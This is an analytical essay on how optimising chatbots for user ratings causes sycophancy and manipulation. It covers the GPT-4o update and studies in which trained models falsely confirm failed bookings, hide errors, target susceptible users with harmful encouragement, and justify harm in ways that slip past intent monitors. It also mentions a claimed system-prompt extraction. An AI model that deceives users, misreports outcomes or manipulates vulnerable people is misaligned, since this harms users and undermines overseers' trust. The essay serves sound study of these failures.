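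GG's behaviour may still have come from a different kind of user feedback. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), another Journal report, describes a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their preferences. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they were popular. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

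It is unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training was. In its main account, OpenAI describes them as an additional reward signal in the April update, but in its first statement it mentions them as part of how it normally teaches its models.

The system prompt is another possible cause. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden prompt, which supposedly told the model to match the user's tone. OpenAI first responded by changing the prompt, which it said was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. But a new instruction can suppress a habit the model learned in training, so even if the change worked, that wouldn't show that the old prompt caused the problem.

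OpenAI could have separated these explanations by training eight models, one for each combination of the three changes (including none), and keeping everything else the same. Comparing them would have shown whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model more sycophantic on their own or only in combination with the other changes. OpenAI's earlier tests of the individual changes couldn't show this because the company wasn't measuring sycophancy at the time.

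A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. When the researchers compared replies to the same task with and without the creatures, the Nerdy reward tended to score the replies with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit also spread to replies written without the Nerdy personality, which shows that a reward applied in one setting can change behaviour in others.

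A similar audit could have compared how the thumbs reward scored flattering and candid replies to the same prompts. This would have been harder than finding goblins, which takes only a word search, because someone has to judge whether praise is deserved.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, but HH, the April update, was available for only about four days. Its reward from thumbs ratings therefore can't explain most of these cases, though a longer reliance on user preferences might have contributed.

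### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released in August 2025, by training against sycophancy directly. Staff scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports these results on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better.

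| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

OpenAI doesn't specify whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, the test would have the same weakness as judging HH by its thumbs-up ratings. Early measurements on live traffic are more reassuring, because they used a random sample of real replies. Sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. These are relative figures, so they don't show how often GPT-5 still flattered people.

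Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* relayed the Journal's report that Altman wanted "better use of user signals".

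User feedback kept its influence, according to OpenAI's documents. GPT-5's router, which chose the model to answer each question, was continuously trained on signals that included users' preferences and measured correctness. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it wrote that feedback from people who preferred the old model's warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day.

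It is hard to tell whether the attachment of users who stayed with GPT-4o counts as approval. One man told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him repair his relationship with his parents. He still approved of it after having months to think about it, which is much stronger evidence than a thumbs-up. But these users were a small, self-selected group, and Altman said the model was causing some users harm they didn't want.

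OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) restated a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep that commitment, OpenAI has to distinguish beneficial from non-beneficial time, which it can't do from usage figures. The document also introduced a public set of tests covering as much of the Model Spec as possible. It said that OpenAI assesses sycophancy separately, but gave no score.

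OpenAI has also tried to make its pre-launch tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Graders then counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. For types of disallowed content whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction in 7.

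If OpenAI had done this with HH, its staff could have read the model's answers to thousands of real requests for advice before any user rated one. They would still have needed a grader for flattery or an audit that could detect it. The method usually regenerates only one reply, so it could also miss flattery that builds up as a user responds to it.

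## Simulated users: how training on feedback produced manipulation

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further using only the simulated users' ratings. In their illustration, a user who is trying to quit smoking asks whether to smoke. The original model strongly advises against it, but after the training on ratings, the model tells some users to go ahead.

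The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses individual replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. It makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

Another language model simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising. They generated about 128,000 opening situations and never reused one within a run, so the chatbot couldn't succeed by memorising replies.

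### Four ways to earn a thumbs-up

The table shows average ratings in each setting for the original model and for a version trained there.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on actions | Talking to a user whose risky choice had gone well | 8.35 | 9.50 |
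| Political questions | Agreement | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In therapy conversations, simulated users described problems such as gambling, drug use or violent anger, and wanted to give in to them. The model learned to encourage these users without mentioning the consequences. When one user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of stealing medicines to sell, the trained model praised the plan and offered practical help.

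In the booking setting, the researchers set up the assistant's booking tool to fail every time. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through, although the error message included an instruction not to give false information. At other times it tried to talk the user out of booking, or asked for more details as if the tool had not failed.

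Some simulated users wanted advice because they were unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model could therefore raise its ratings by getting users to go ahead. It learned to play down the dangers, and users took the harmful action much more often.

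In the political setting, users' wording hinted at their views. The model was fairly agreeable to begin with, and training made it endorse even extreme positions, including political violence.

These habits appeared within a few rounds and sometimes carried over to settings where the model hadn't trained. The version trained to give advice on actions also lied consistently about bookings, with an average rating of 7.68 there. The version trained on political questions didn't show this carry-over and scored 2.46 on bookings, slightly less than the original model.

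### Targeting two users in a hundred

Every user in those experiments gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic in therapy conversations, where many people would value hard truths, so they added a second group of users who preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes describing the susceptible users as trusting or dependent on it and the others as independent.

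Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers showed it two nearly identical profiles of a restaurant owner worried about his temper, one independent and one trusting. It offered the independent owner help with managing stress, but told the trusting one that his staff and family were to blame and that he should shout at them more.

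The next table gives average ratings from each group. The last column combines them to show what a company would see if 2% of its users were susceptible.

| Version of the model | Susceptible users | Other users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only on susceptible users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A model that encouraged everybody's worst ideas would get very low ratings from most users, and the company would notice. The model that targeted susceptible users raised the average rating. Almost nine-tenths of that increase came from ordinary users, who rated its replies higher than the original model's. Ratings from susceptible users rose only about half as much as they did when the model trained only on them, so by this measure the targeting was incomplete.

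Reading a sample of transcripts might not reveal the problem either. Even if every conversation with a susceptible user went badly, a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of these conversations.

The model learned to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't describe anyone as trusting. In follow-up tests, half the users were susceptible, and the notes gave users' favourite colours instead of describing their personalities. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red and not in those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had with the original notes, perhaps because a note that someone is gullible makes a model more careful. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by their responses. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations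 with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

### Why safety data and filters fell short

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public collections of human judgements about safe and unsafe replies, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

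One of those tests measures how much a user's suggestion changes the model's answers to quiz questions. Another measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third estimates the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence will be toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

| Version of the model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
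|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The therapy model trained with safety data looked safer than the original on every test but still encouraged harm. The booking model, which lied about reservations, scored the same as before training. The tests detected some change in the political model and in the therapy model trained only on susceptible users. They missed the targeted version of the therapy model, probably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

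The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and to remove those it judged harmful before training. Two of the four designs tested had the model give a simple verdict, one of them with a list of principles to apply. A third had it rate harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, and the fourth used rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no design was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

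For bookings, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage people from booking. One user wanted a film festival pass and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. If an honest report of the error scores 3 points, a false confirmation 9 and gentle discouragement 7, discouragement becomes the highest-rated reply once the filter removes the false confirmations. The judge often let these replies through, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

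In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the seriously harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them by training on borderline replies that the judge had accepted. If slightly indulgent replies regularly get better ratings than neutral ones, training makes the model more indulgent. Even when a filter discards the worst replies, the model can become much more indulgent than the examples it has seen.

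Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe a similar problem with paired comparisons. People's preferences between replies don't distinguish quality from bias, so when good replies also carry a bias, the reward model learns to favour both. Existing techniques for making this training more robust didn't fully remove the problem without making the replies worse.

In a longer preprint, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a therapy model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive, so a monitor that looked only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases. Training had never involved the scratchpad, so the distorted reasoning was a side effect of rewarding the replies. The researchers had to prompt the model heavily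 to get detailed reasoning, and such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

### Rewarding what the user cannot see

A user who is told their table is reserved and can't see the error has good reason to be pleased, so better judgement by users wouldn't fix the booking problem. This is a case of partial observability, in which the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened.

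Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does under these conditions. Let G(s) be the true value to the user of a sequence of events s. The user sees only part of it, o, and forms a belief about the rest. Their feedback reflects the expected value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here B(s′ | o) is the probability the user assigns to each possible sequence s′ after seeing o. Ordinary training on this feedback maximises G_obs, so it favours whatever looks best to the user.

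Suppose a real booking is worth 10 to the user, a false confirmation −5, and an honest report of failure 2, because the user can then try elsewhere. If the user believes that 95% of confirmations are true, any confirmation looks worth

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25

The false confirmation therefore scores 9.25, while the honest report scores 2. The honest report would score higher only if the user doubted more than about 53% of confirmations.

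Lang and colleagues found a threshold like this in a simulation of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The assistant learned to hide them when the simulated user was too trusting, and the change in behaviour came at exactly the level of trust the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues don't analyse assistants that report on their own work, but the result also applies to them if we count their messages as events the user sees.

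Their main theorem uses two kinds of error. Overestimation, E⁺, is the amount by which events look better than they are, and underestimation, E⁻, is the amount by which they look worse, each averaged over everything a policy does. Take a policy that looks best to the user but isn't truly best, and compare it with one that is truly best but doesn't look it. If the same events always look the same to the user, the first policy must show at least one of two faults:

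- Deceptive inflation: it increases overestimation and so looks better than the truly best policy.
- Overjustification: it reduces underestimation but does worse for the user, for example by burying them in technical logs to prove that it did the work.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. For any policy,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

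The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so the left side is larger. The right side must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both.

Engineers could try to correct for what users don't see, but even knowing users' beliefs perfectly might not be enough. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the user's feedback can't show how they would value those two cases separately. In four small tests, training that allowed for the user's limited view found the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck.

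### From simulated users to real ones

A language model playing someone with a drug problem may reward encouragement more readily than a real person would. Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users need only resemble a small minority, since the model being trained could find and target 2% of users. This is a good reply if such people exist, leave ratings and give the model some way to recognise them, so evidence on how real users rate risky conversations is important. The simulation also rated every reply, whereas Meta AI's users left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. A company would therefore need many more conversations to produce the same effect, but a large company has enough.

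The settings were also unrealistic because real booking tools don't fail every time and harmful choices don't reliably lead to good experiences. The researchers acknowledge both points and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations. Their results don't predict how often it would emerge.

An 8-billion-parameter model is also very small by current standards. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased there too. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the problem is in the feedback. In early tests, another method produced similar results more slowly. But their training could reward only replies that the model wrote. A stronger model with more robust safety training might rarely write a harmful reply in the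 first place, leaving little to reinforce. The experiments don't show whether this would outweigh the effect of better training methods.

Williams and colleagues didn't train on real users, which would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically difficult. They point to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested real people on less sensitive tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a model on people's judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge whether the results were correct. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

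| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. They had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people tend to run. The judges could see the whole passage or program but didn't have time to examine it fully, so they were in much the same position as the user who can't see a failed booking.

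Williams and colleagues argue that ordinary users should be easier to exploit than paid judges, because a chatbot may have a lot of information about a user and usually has none about a judge. Wen and colleagues provide good evidence that training can make models more misleading even to people paid to be accurate. But their model couldn't distinguish between judges, so the study doesn't show whether training on real feedback would lead a model to target susceptible people.

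A later study, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), found a much smaller effect from a minority of users. Making 10% of the users biased raised a model's deception rate from 26.9% to 30.5% when it trained by imitating the conversations, and from 27.9% to 31.1% when it trained with KTO. These are averages, so the model's treatment of particular users could have changed more.

Williams and colleagues also mention a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app. They think the published messages resemble their models' behaviour and could have resulted from Chai's training for engagement. That is possible, but the resemblance can't establish the cause.

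*CharacterFlywheel* describes social chatbots that Meta built on a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, and tested on real users. Meta's engineers used predicted thumbs-ups and continued chatting to select training examples, and said it was an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning. Seven of the eight versions they released raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. For one version, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new chatbot's replies higher more than 70% of the time, yet engagement fell. The engineers could detect that failure because the tests measured average engagement, but a version that manipulated 2% of its users could raise the average and pass.

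## Do users reward flattery and harmful answers? Evidence from ratings

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to encourage harmful wishes because simulated users rated encouragement highly. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and Meta published large studies of how real people judge such answers. The Anthropic and Stanford studies found that people tend to give good ratings to answers that take their side, including some that mislead them. The Meta study found that the preference for agreement is small on average and often strongest when the user is right.

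### Ratings of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might distort what users believe, value or do. They call this disempowerment potential. It is present when Claude confirms a doubtful belief, such as that the user's colleagues are conspiring against them. It is also present when the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person, or lets Claude make or script personal decisions. A language model graded each kind of potential from none to severe, and over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

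Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations to which users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. This was true of all three kinds. The pattern was also consistent across subject areas, so it doesn't simply reflect users giving faulty code a thumbs-down.

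The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Ratings were well below the baseline when users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't theirs, but above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs. In the December conversations, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Others had come to believe elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most still believed them.

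People can mark down only the mistakes they notice. Someone who regrets sending a message knows something went wrong, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks Claude helped them uncover it, much as the user with a false booking confirmation thinks they have a table. Training on these ratings would discourage the advice that users regretted and encourage responses that foster false beliefs.

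However, part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised actions against a user's values by expressions of regret, and a user who regrets following advice is likely to give it a thumbs-down. They recognised false beliefs partly by comments such as "you've opened my eyes", which are close to a good review. Someone who followed bad advice and never returned to complain wouldn't appear among the regretful users. The ratings therefore can't show how often harmful advice gets a thumbs-up.

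The finding about potential has a different weakness, because a conversation with potential for harm may not have caused any. A conversation can get a moderate grade because the user kept asking what to do, and some of those users may have received good advice that deserved its thumbs-up. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more cautious replies. The sample also includes only people who chose to rate.

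Sharma and colleagues also examined how the subjects of rated conversations changed over about 14 months. In months when mental health made up more of the conversations, a larger share of the mental-health conversations had disempowerment potential (a correlation of 0.92). For software development the correlation was −0.92. This is weak evidence about what users like, because any two quantities that rise over the same months will be correlated. The researchers also point out that the pattern could arise even if users disliked disempowering conversations in every subject, but less in some than in others.

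### What a preference model rewarded

A company may train its chatbot on a preference model, a reward model that learns from people's choices between replies, instead of directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one.

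If the preference model had scored disempowering replies higher, as the users who left ratings appeared to, choosing from more replies should have increased the share of disempowering ones. The share hardly changed, so the preference model neither pushed Claude strongly towards such replies nor steered it away from them. The model that graded the replies also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference between them.

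Choosing the best of 32 replies is fairly light optimisation. It moves a policy about 1.6 units on the scale Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimisation, and some of their experiments went twice as far.

### Advice that people liked and that made them less willing to apologise

Experiments can show how similar people rate different replies, which Claude's logs can't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment,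 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

The table shows the effect of sycophantic replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants reported | Imagined disputes, warm or neutral tone | Imagined disputes, "human" or "AI" adviser | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
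| Would ask this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A company that looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the sycophantic version was better. Participants also trusted it more, and often described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Participants rated replies lower when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written them, but the replies influenced their judgement just as much.

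The experiments compared only approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. So the results don't show whether people would prefer flattery to a tactful reply that helped them see the other side. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between a flattering reply and a critical one. When participants discussed real conflicts, they gave the chatbot only their side of the story, and some of the people it affirmed may have been right.

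The right amount of agreement depends partly on what the user wants from a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a published response to a letter about the study, they accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

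### Which answers people chose

The Meta study dealt with this problem by checking whether each user deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of people's choices between answers, the usual data for training a preference model:

- Chatbot Arena, where members of the public ask their own questions and vote between two answers.
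- HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.
- Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four answers, as part of a project on differences in values.

A language model gave each claim a user made a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a test on 299 answers, the model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time on whether an answer agreed inappropriately with the user. In all 24 mismatches, the model flagged the answer and the majority of judges didn't.

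The next table shows how often the answer people preferred was more or less agreeable than the one they rejected. The gap is the difference in percentage points.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

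Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then grouped the comparisons by type of claim.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
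| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When a factual claim was valid, people in all three collections preferred the more agreeable answer, as they should. A company that counted every agreeable answer as flattery would therefore overestimate how much its users like flattery.

Users favored unwarranted agreement only slightly. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 6.6% and 6.5%. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, which is about twice the difference for inappropriate agreement. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of wrong corrections.

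But the +23.4 in Chatbot Arena is hard to explain this way, because it concerns moral claims that the grader considered invalid. Users' attitudes also mattered. Arena users who made an invalid claim of any kind but seemed open to correction slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5).

Two other language models regraded part of the data and also found a positive gap in every collection. However, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random grading errors tend to shrink the measured difference, so the true preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger than it appears in the tables.

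### Different people, questions and moments

The findings conflict less than they first appear to. Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes involved people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, and the closest match in Meta's data is the row for invalid moral claims. Agreement with these claims was also popular in Chatbot Arena, where people ask their own questions. It was much less popular with HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who only imagined having written the request, and people in Community Alignment showed no clear preference for it.

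This order fits the idea that people reward unwarranted agreement mainly when their own conduct is in question. But the collections also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so this is only a plausible explanation. Language doesn't seem to explain the low overall figure for Community Alignment, since the gap among its English conversations was even smaller, at +0.7. Some of the researchers who made that collection also worked on the Meta study, so it would be useful for others to repeat the comparison.

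Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any group of more than 100 comparisons, and in a group close to that minimum, sampling error alone could also move the gap by 10 points or more. The −2.3 may therefore reflect no preference at all, but the +23.4 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The studies also measured different faults. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed earlier tests and found five approaches to measuring sycophancy, none of which measured how people perceive it. The 2026 studies include people's judgements but define the fault in different ways. For example, if Claude writes someone's break-up message, Sharma and colleagues may count that as potential to distort the user's actions, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues would leave it out if the request contains no claim that could be right or wrong.

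Users made nearly all of these judgements soon after the answer, before they had lived with the consequences. The main exception is the Claude users who had already acted on its advice and regretted it, and they gave low ratings. If Cheng and colleagues had asked their participants again a month later, after an apology had or hadn't been made, some might have changed their minds about which advice was good.

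### How a small preference could grow in training

In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". Cheng and colleagues reply more cautiously that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their results weaken the simple version of this account, in which human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. But a preference that is weak on average can still have a large effect once engineers optimise for it.

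One way this could happen starts with people who are right. Suppose 80% of the claims in a collection are valid, with a gap of +14 in favour of agreement, and 20% are invalid, with a gap of −5 because people prefer to be corrected. The average gap is

0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × (−5) = +10.2

which is close to the figure for HH-RLHF. A preference model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones will learn the average and reward agreement with both. The chatbot would then learn to endorse false claims even though everyone who made one preferred correction.

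Training can enlarge this error. Under the usual objective, where β is the weight on the drift penalty, the best policy changes the odds of an agreeable reply as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

In the Bradley-Terry model, winning 28.4% of comparisons and losing 19.8% corresponds to a score gap of log(28.4/19.8), or about 0.36. The gap for Community Alignment is about 0.10. The table assumes that the original model endorses false claims 10% of the time, that the preference model applies the average gap to them, and that the replies are otherwise equally good.

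| Weight on the drift penalty (β) | Endorses false claims, Chatbot Arena gap | Endorses false claims, Community Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 23% |

The weak preference has little effect when the penalty is heavy, but when the penalty is light, a reply that wins only 59% of untied comparisons becomes the chatbot's usual response. Optimisation exaggerates learned preferences in either direction, so the same formula would nearly eliminate false agreement if the preference model detected false claims and scored agreement with them low enough.

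Evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that optimising Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy. The more recent test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no substantial change, but it used a different preference model and measured disempowering replies in general rather than sycophancy specifically.

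Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a preference growing during training, but it came from an AI judge. For each of 20 values, they wrote two sets of grading instructions, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The instructions for supportiveness, for example, told the judge to reward answers that validated the user's views. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's scores and measured how often the model agreed inappropriately.

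| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge emphasised the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 points |
| 250 | +1.07 points |
| 500 | +1.66 points |
| 1,000 | +2.95 points |

By the end, the model agreed inappropriately more often under the emphasising instructions for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and with 20 values chosen at random the differences went in both directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can amplify a judge's preference for agreement, but it doesn't establish how often judges have that preference. The researchers didn't train a model on any of the three collections of human choices, which would have directly tested whether the preferences in them are strong enough to matter.

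### Sycophancy without user ratings

Models can also become more sycophantic without being trained on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in ordinary chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models to imitate them. The models' error rate on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Two models trained on colder versions of the same replies did about as well as before, or better, so the warmth seems to have caused the extra errors.

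User feedback could increase sycophancy indirectly by rewarding warmth. The chatbots that Meta trained to earn hearts became more cheerful, and based on Ibrahim and colleagues' results, a warmer chatbot may also agree with more false beliefs. That could happen even if no user preferred a false answer to a true one. But this depends on users rewarding warmth itself, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warm, human-like tone had no significant overall effect on how people rated the replies.

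Information about the user can have a similar effect without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Invented users state their views more plainly than real ones, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. Still, OpenAI's April 2025 update changed how ChatGPT used memory and added the thumbs reward, so some of the flattery users noticed may have come from its stored memories of them.

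## Methods for detecting and correcting the misreading

To find out whether it is misreading its users, a company needs evidence of what they want from a source other than the signal it is optimising. To correct the error, it has to train on some of that evidence and hold out the rest to check the result.

### Comparing the signal with an independent measure

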